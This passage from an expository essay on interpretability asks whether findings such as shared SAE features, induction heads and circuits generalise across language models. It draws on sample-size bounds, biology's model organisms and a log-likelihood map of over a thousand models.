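Ognev and colleagues built such a dictionary for four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. It has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into feature scores, and its own decoder, which turns the scores back into activations. The selected features are those with the highest combined scores:

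I = the k features with the largest values of Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖

Here a_m is the list of scores from model m, and k is 128. Dividing by the length of the list keeps any one model from dominating. Without this step, Gemma, whose activations are far larger than those of some other models, contributed 93% of the total.

In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's scores, which prepares the dictionary for use on a single model. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing each model's activations, both from its own scores and from every other model's scores.

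The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the four models' activations, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. When features were selected separately for each model, the median correlation of a feature's activity between models was 0.785. On an average token, 59 of the 128 selected features were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

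New models can be added without changing the dictionary, because only their own encoder and decoder need training. Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks, reached 97% of the reconstruction quality of its own SAE, and the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B matched its own SAE.

#### A shared space with one adapter pair per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first trained adapters that translate activations from the middle of each model into a shared 3,072-dimensional space. They then trained one ordinary SAE on the translated activations. The four source models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. They added OLMo 2 7B later, without training the SAE on it.

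The researchers gave pairs of models the same text and compared the 32 active features in each model. The overlap (features active in both, divided by features active in either) was 0.591 to 0.614 between the source models, so about 24 of the 32 features were the same. Two random sets would overlap by about 0.001. For pairs that included OLMo, the overlap was 0.602 to 0.613.

The results for OLMo look like a test on an unseen model, but only the SAE had not seen it. OLMo's adapter was trained to minimise

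reconstruction error + ‖z_OLMo(x) − z̄(x)‖²

where z_OLMo(x) is OLMo's translated activation for a text x, and z̄(x) is the average of the four source models' translated activations for the same text. The adapter's job was to make OLMo look like the others. Once it had done so, an SAE that worked on them was bound to activate many of the same features for OLMo.

#### How much of the agreement comes from training

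The source models' adapters were also trained to agree. One part of their loss rewarded translating one model's activations into another's, and another part pulled translations of the same text together and pushed translations of different texts apart. The overlap of about 0.6 therefore shows that these models can share a set of features, but it is a poor estimate of how similar the models were to begin with.

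The same problem affects SharedSAE. Its correlation of 0.785 between different models is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two SAEs trained separately on the same model. Different models can't be more similar to each other than a model is to itself, so part of the 0.785 must come from training the dictionary jointly.

Ognev and colleagues provide some evidence about how much of the correlation comes from training that encourages agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, they removed the reward for reconstructing one model from another's scores, and the correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698. Some pressure to agree remained even then, because the models still had to share a selection of features during training. Separately trained SAEs, which have no such pressure, gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.45. These probably understate the models' similarity, because any two SAEs disagree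 somewhat.

In a simpler test without SAEs, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and applied it to new text. On average, it explained 61% of the variation in the second model's activations. The map is also fitted, but it couldn't predict activations on unseen text unless the two models represented much of the same information.

They also tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which it had not been trained on, and the median correlation was still 0.72. They conclude that the sharing is a property of the models, not of the training text. The result shows that the agreement isn't limited to one collection of texts. But the test used the same encoders, which had been trained to agree, so it can't separate the models' own similarity from the effect of that training.

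A shared dictionary is also poor at finding differences between models. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 features that seemed specific to one model and found that only 24 were, 21 of them in Gemma. The loss favours features that help to reconstruct every model, so the count would probably be low even if each model had many features of its own. Some of those features could be in the fifth of the variation that the dictionary doesn't explain.

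#### Models that didn't fit

Kim and colleagues chose their models with a preliminary test. They fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama 3.2 3B, then measured how often the map identified the matching text among 4,096. Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 scored 98.6% to 99.6%. They excluded Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi-1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, which all scored below 5%. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama produced the same split.

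The overlap of 0.6 describes only models that had already passed a similarity test, which more than half of the candidates failed. The failures are weak evidence that the rejected models have unusual features, though. Scores near either 100% or zero suggest a technical obstacle, such as a few extreme values that spoil the linear map, more than a gradual difference in what the models represent. Ognev and colleagues included the smaller Gemma 3 1B without trouble, even when they used activations from the middle of the model. Researchers could check this explanation by repeating the test on the rejected models at several depths and with different rescalings of their activations.

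### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a much broader convergence, in which networks trained on different data and for different purposes, even on images and on text, are moving toward a shared representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same reality, and a network that gets good enough at predicting either will end up representing that reality.

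Their main measure asks whether two models agree about which items are similar. For each item x, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model's activations, N_a(x) and N_b(x), and calculates

alignment = average over x of |N_a(x) ∩ N_b(x)| / k

If k is 10 and the models share three neighbours for a typical item, the alignment is 0.3. The models don't need the same width or coordinates, and the measure can compare a vision model with a language model using pictures and their captions.

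Huh and colleagues found that vision models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, and that language models that were better at predicting text were more closely aligned with vision models. They suggest that fewer representations suit a model that has to solve many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to learn one of them.

Researchers dispute how far this convergence goes. Ognev and colleagues cite *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which examines convergence between images and text at scale, as evidence of the dispute. They treat the hypothesis as background that their own results don't depend on. One reason for caution is that the measured agreement depends on how many items the researcher includes. Models that agree on broad categories can easily agree on neighbours in a small, varied collection, but agreement is harder in a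 very large one, where the nearest neighbours differ only in details.

The shared dictionaries don't test the central claim that *stronger* models are more alike. SharedSAE's original models are all about the same size, and Kim and colleagues rejected several models larger than some they kept. Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models converge faster across seeds fits the hypothesis better. But those runs had the same architecture and training text, so they provide little evidence about convergence between models that differ in both.

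### Why matching features don't establish matching circuits

A correlation between two features shows that they are active on the same tokens, but not which components produced them or how later layers use them. GPT-2 and Pythia could have closely matching features for names and still use them differently to identify an indirect object, as Sun and Toneva's results suggest they partly do.

Matching features can also miss a step that both models perform. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which is where a transformer records the pair of tokens it needs for induction. Mamba stores the corresponding pair in a layer's internal state, so someone who compared only the SAE features might conclude that Mamba lacks this step.

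Ognev and colleagues tested the meaning of shared features separately from their effect. They had a language model write descriptions of 100 shared features and scored the descriptions in each of the four models. Scores for how clearly a description fitted a feature correlated at more than 0.9 between models. Scores for whether changing the feature caused the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the researchers chose the description.

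They also added a feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement, because a feature for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. In steering tests on 12 features, the features for geological layers and text in capitals shifted the output of all four models as expected, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition did so in only three. Features that detect a particular kind of token, such as the names of months, did not shift any model's output as expected, so a feature can reliably detect the name of a month without causing the model to write one.

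An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how similar representations can lead to different outputs. They ran one model up to its middle layer, translated its activation at the last token and inserted it into a second model, which completed the prediction. The completed prediction matched the second model's usual one 72% to 88% of the time, although the two models on their own agreed on only 59% to 67% of predictions. When the prompt asked which AI model was speaking, an activation translated from Llama into Qwen produced the answer "I am Qwen". Qwen's upper layers could evidently use what Llama's lower layers had computed, but they used it to give Qwen's answer. The researchers left Qwen's own activations for the earlier tokens in place, where the upper layers could still use them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the answer depended on the translated activation.

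## What a few models can show about the rest

How many models a study needs to examine depends on what it claims. Kim and colleagues compared features in five models, Choe and colleagues studied factual recall in 17, and Wang and colleagues found the indirect object identification circuit in one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model can have the mechanism | One model, studied closely | Name movers in GPT-2 small |
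| Every model has it | No sample proves it, and one exception refutes it | Induction heads, which one-layer models lack |
| Most models have it | A sample of unrelated models | Early MLPs supply facts |
| A design choice causes it | Models that differ only in that choice | Weaker attention sinks with query-key normalisation |
| A particular deployed model has it | That model | A refusal direction in a company's current chatbot |

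An existence claim needs only one model, but it still has to be true of that model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show how the evidence can fall short. If a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a request, that shows only an association. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they do affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Claiming that a certain change would have stopped one particular harmful answer requires even stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues criticise researchers for often reporting associations as effects.

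A real effect can also mislead researchers about what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Ablating an attention head is also a sudden silencing, so its effect could exaggerate what the head contributes.

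Researchers usually narrow a claim when they find an exception. This is reasonable for induction heads, because there is a known reason why they need more than one layer. But if researchers excluded every model family that failed a test, without knowing why it failed, the claim would become just a list of results.

More abstract claims are also more likely to hold across models, and Hu and colleagues advise researchers to check which level of description is stable. But a claim can be too abstract to be informative. For example, "Both models find the name that occurs only once" adds little to the fact that both get the answer right.

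### How much a sample can show

Suppose a share p of all models have some mechanism, and researchers test n models drawn independently and at random. The chance that all n have the mechanism is pⁿ. If all of them do, the 95% lower bound on p is the value that would have given this result a 5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency |
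| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 17 | 0.84 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Finding a mechanism in the one model tested is compatible with only one model in 20 having it. Even that overstates the evidence if researchers discovered the mechanism in that model. They chose the mechanism because it was there, so the discovery shouldn't count towards the number of models tested.

The formula also assumes that the models are unrelated. Choe and colleagues' 17 models come from only four lineages (GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama and Qwen), since DeepSeek built its models on Qwen and Llama. The 17 models didn't all recall facts in the same way, but if they had, the lower bound would be 0.84 if we counted them as 17 independent models and 0.47 if we counted them as four.

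The right figure is probably somewhere in between. As a rough model, let one member of each lineage be an independent draw. Each of the other 13 models copies its lineage's first member with probability c and is otherwise a fresh draw. The chance that all 17 have the mechanism is then

p⁴ × [c + (1 − c)p]¹³

Setting this to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.74 when c is 0.5 and 0.55 when c is 0.9. When c is 0.5, the 17 models give the same bound as about ten unrelated ones. The value of c depends on the mechanism and on how the models are related. It should often be close to 1 for a base model and a lightly fine-tuned copy. It must be lower for two sizes of Llama, since Choe and colleagues got different results from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

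A single exception disproves a universal claim but only weakens a claim about frequency. If 16 of 17 unrelated models had the mechanism, the lower bound on its frequency would still be 0.75.

All these bounds are optimistic for released models, because the models studied are not a random sample. Developers copy successful designs from each other, and researchers prefer models that are popular and easy to run. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented in studies. Testing more models of the same kind makes the bound look better without correcting the bias.

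### Why biologists can extrapolate from a fly

There are about nine million species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), and biologists study very few of them in depth. Yet in the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group worked out basic mechanisms of inheritance in fruit flies and applied the results to moths, cats, rabbits and plants, without having taken a random sample of species.

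*What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) distinguishes an organism's *representational target*, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its *representational scope*, the range of organisms to which they expect the results to apply. When physiologists studied breathing in frogs, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals. The scope often depends on what Ankeny and Leonelli call a promissory note, an assumption that the project itself doesn't test.

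Later work sometimes confirms the assumption that findings from one model apply to others. Biologists identified genes that control programmed cell death in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, and others then found corresponding genes in humans. Wang and colleagues studied a clearly defined task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, but later work still had to establish whether their findings applied to other models.

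Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, ask what justifies applying findings from one organism to another. Sometimes biologists use a finding in the first organism only to decide what to look for in the second, and then check the second directly instead of extrapolating.

In other cases they rely on circumstantial evidence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells fire by studying the giant axon of a squid, whose size makes it easy to experiment on. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects on excitable tissue from frogs, crustaceans and mammals, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the mechanism they had found in the squid might be the same in those animals.

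Biologists can also use shared ancestry to infer traits they haven't measured. Nobody has measured the metabolic rate of a living colossal squid, so researchers estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. If several relatives have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too, and the colossal squid probably inherited it. The inference is safer when the ancestor is recent and the trait is basic, because evolution seldom changes basic traits.

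Findings from one species may not apply to another, even when the two share an ancestor. Ankeny and Leonelli note that *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are highly specialised animals whose genes often differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts. Biologists also tend to choose species that are easy to keep and breed, which favours those with simple life cycles.

Results from animals standardised for the laboratory may also be a poor guide to humans, who vary a great deal and respond to their surroundings, according to BJPS Review of Books' *Rachel A Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, Model Organisms*. Some biomedical researchers now re-expose laboratory mice to microbes to make them more like human patients.

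Biologists rarely work with a single strain. According to Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020), much fruit fly research uses two standard strains alongside others, and comparing them helps to show which mutations matter. Comparing copies of GPT-2 small retrained with different random seeds would similarly help to show which differences between them matter.

### What transformers have in common

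One objection to using neural networks as models of animals, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the two share no evolutionary history. The objection is weaker when one network is used as a model of another, because networks can share weights, an objective, training text or a design.

Among language models, the closest thing to common ancestry is being fine-tuned from the same base model. Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects in boxes still worked in Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuned models seem to be an exception to Levy and Currie's view that inference from ancestry is unique to biology, or nearly so. If several models fine-tuned from one base have a mechanism, the base probably had it, and so will most other models made from that base. This reasoning doesn't apply to models with no common ancestor, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, because neither inherited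 its circuits from the other or from a third model.

Similarities between models from different lineages are better compared to *homoplasy*, the biological term for similar traits that evolved independently, such as the wings of birds and bats. All these models learn to predict the next token. If one way of doing part of that job is much better than the alternatives, training may arrive at it repeatedly. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for this because they work directly on sequences of tokens, and copying a repeated sequence clearly helps prediction. But a shared problem can have several solutions. Insect wings are built quite differently from bird wings, and Mamba completes repeated sequences without any attention heads.

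Shared training text probably matters too, as the close match between Pythia's features and Mamba's suggests. The overlap between Llama's training text and Qwen's is unknown. Knowing that two models share a design mainly helps rule out mechanisms the design can't support. Models with the same layers can carry out the same computations, but they may not learn the same ones.

Distillation complicates the lineages of models, much as horizontal gene transfer complicates those of bacteria, which can acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. Some microbiologists argue that this transfer undermines generalisations across single-celled organisms by blurring their lineages. DeepSeek's small reasoning models all learned from R1, but in Choe and colleagues' tests most of them still recalled facts much as their Qwen or Llama base models did. At least for factual recall, a model's starting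 weights seem to matter more than its teacher.

For most claims about transformers, circumstantial evidence like Hodgkin and Huxley's looks more promising than shared ancestry as a basis for generalizing. Researchers could run a quick test on many models, such as checking for induction heads with repeated random tokens, and then work out the mechanism in detail in one or two. But different mechanisms can pass the same test, as the two apparent ways of building an induction head do.

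### Relying on universality

The research strategy that takes the least effort is to study one convenient model and assume that others work in a similar way. If the universality hypothesis is largely true, this is also the most productive strategy, because every study adds to the same body of knowledge. The best example supporting the hypothesis is induction heads, which researchers have found in many model families.

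Nobody can yet tell in advance which findings will carry over from one model to another. GPT-2 and Pythia both have induction heads, but Sun and Toneva's test suggests that the two models use only partly similar algorithms to identify indirect objects. If researchers all assume that findings carry over, they won't run the comparisons that could show otherwise.

A method developed on one model can be useful in others even when its findings, such as a circuit in GPT-2 small, don't apply to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and knowledge editing to other kinds of model, including Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. Similarly, geneticists developed a system for switching on chosen genes in fruit flies and now also use it in frogs, zebrafish and mice.

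### Sampling unrelated models

Only a varied sample of models can support a claim that a mechanism is common. Including a few unusual models can make a sample much more varied. In the journal *Genetics*, for example, species outside the official list of model organisms appeared in 25% of articles in 2010 but accounted for 75% of the diversity of species studied.

The main objection to a varied sample is that it gives little idea of why some models have a mechanism and others don't, since model families differ in so many ways at once. It is also hard to know which models are unrelated, because anyone can fine-tune a public model and release it under a new name.

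#### A map of 1,018 models

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) provides a way to check. The study gave 1,018 models the same 10,000 short passages from the Pile and calculated how probable each model considered each passage. Each score is a log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the passage's tokens, so each model has a list of 10,000 numbers. The method subtracts the model's own average from its list, and then subtracts the average across all models for each passage. If q_i is the resulting list for model i and N is the number of passages, the distance between two lists approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models:

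KL(p_i, p_j) ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / 2N

Suppose one model scores three passages at −700, −800 and −900, and another scores them at −700, −850 and −850. The differences are 0, 50 and −50. Their squares average 1,667, and the estimated divergence is half that, or 833 nats per passage. For passages of the length used in the study, that is about 1.2 bits per byte. A third model with scores of −710, −810 and −910 would be at distance zero from the first, because the method ignores a constant difference.

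The approximation assumes that both models predict the passages well. It saves a lot of compute because each model processes the passages only once, and no pair of models has to be run together.

Measuring the distance between models could reveal relationships that their names don't. The ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B are all within 0.33 bits per byte of it, and nine have Llama 3 in their names. The other, bagel-8b, is 0.16 bits per byte away, so it is very probably also a Llama 3 derivative. A researcher would learn much less from testing Llama 3 8B and bagel-8b than they could from testing two unrelated models.

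But distance on the map doesn't always show whether models are related. Google built CodeGemma 2B on Gemma, yet its ten nearest neighbours are all coding models from other developers, and the closest is 2.5 bits per byte away. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model is closer to a mixture-of-experts model from the same company (0.19) than to its own chat version (0.36).

To choose which models to study, researchers could start with developers' records of which models come from which, then use the map to find related models missing from the records. They could divide the map into clusters and take a typical model from each. Picking the models that are farthest apart would be a mistake, since some of the most isolated ones may be faulty.

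Distance on the map measures only how much models' outputs differ, so two models that are close together can still compute similar probabilities in different ways. *Start Making Sense(s)* points to biological neural networks in which different mechanisms produce almost indistinguishable activity. A sample of models that looks redundant on the map could therefore contain several mechanisms.

The choice of texts and models also limits what the map can show. Models trained on the Pile tend to predict its passages unusually well, which affects where they appear on the map. The study took most of its models from the most downloaded ones with 1 to 13 billion weights, so it leaves out GPT-2 small and the largest models.

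### Training matched models

To find out whether a design choice causes a mechanism, researchers have to train models that differ only in that choice. OlmPool does this for normalisation and attention, and PolyPythias shows how much variation to expect from the random seed alone. Without a measure of seed variation, researchers can't tell whether a difference between two designs is larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

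Training many matched models is expensive. The 26 OlmPool models were trained on 3.9 trillion tokens in total, fewer than the first stage of pretraining can use for a single Olmo 3 model. To train many models, researchers have to make each one small or train it briefly, and some mechanisms may not appear in such models. Bertsch and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for retrieval heads.

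Joshi and colleagues connect the remaining step to *transportability*, the part of causal inference that deals with when a result from one setting holds in another. Answering that question requires knowing how the settings differ. Researchers know this in a matched experiment, because they chose the difference, but not for a commercial model whose design and data are undisclosed.

Trott addresses the related objection that generalisation is too hard to study because most models lack extra seeds and checkpoints. He replies that the difficulty doesn't make the question less important, and that not every study needs every kind of data. For example, researchers can test without training checkpoints whether a circuit is at a similar depth in several models.

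### Studying the deployed model

Someone who has to decide whether a particular chatbot is safe can avoid most of these problems by studying that chatbot. Comparing other models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, cannot replace this, because the chatbot might lack a mechanism found in every model tested so far or have one found in no other model.

Outsiders usually can't examine the internals of the most capable models because companies don't release the weights. Findings about a model can also go out of date quickly. Much of the work may still apply if the next version is a fine-tuned copy, but researchers could have to start again if it is newly pretrained.

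This strategy fits the view that interpretability is only descriptive, a series of case studies with no need for general laws. Trott concedes that generalisation would not be a concern if that view were right. But he replies that researchers in the field do look for universal circuits, and that near-universality would make their work far more manageable. The second point explains why researchers would want universality to be true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

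Even a case study of one model has to generalise, because an auditor tests a limited set of prompts and wants to know how the model will behave on others. Joshi and colleagues stress that changing refusal on the tested prompts doesn't establish that the change will work against new ways of getting round refusal.

### Automating the analysis

If software could find the relevant circuits in any new model within hours, researchers could examine each model as it came out and would have little need to extrapolate from others. They could also repeat the analysis across seeds and checkpoints, which is far too much work to do by hand.

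It is hard to know when to trust software that automates interpretability research. Developers can test it only on models where they already know the answer, such as GPT-2 small or models with planted behaviours. Using it on other models would still require a generalisation, in this case that methods which work on the test models will work on new ones. Methods don't always transfer this way. The logit lens, for example, worked on GPT-2 but failed on GPT-Neo.

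Trott gives two other reasons why automation would not remove the need for a theory of generalisation. One is that such a theory would explain what makes two models alike or different, which is worth knowing in its own right and is a sign of progress in the field. This won't persuade someone who only wants to audit the next model. His more practical reason is that automated analysis would describe a huge number of circuits, and researchers would need a shared vocabulary to say which of them match and in what respect.

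He hopes that the field will eventually have something like a phylogeny, a classification that predicts which models share which mechanisms. Automated tools would make such predictions much easier to test. Researchers could write down the circuits they expect in an unexamined model, based on its design, data and ancestry, and then run the tools to check.
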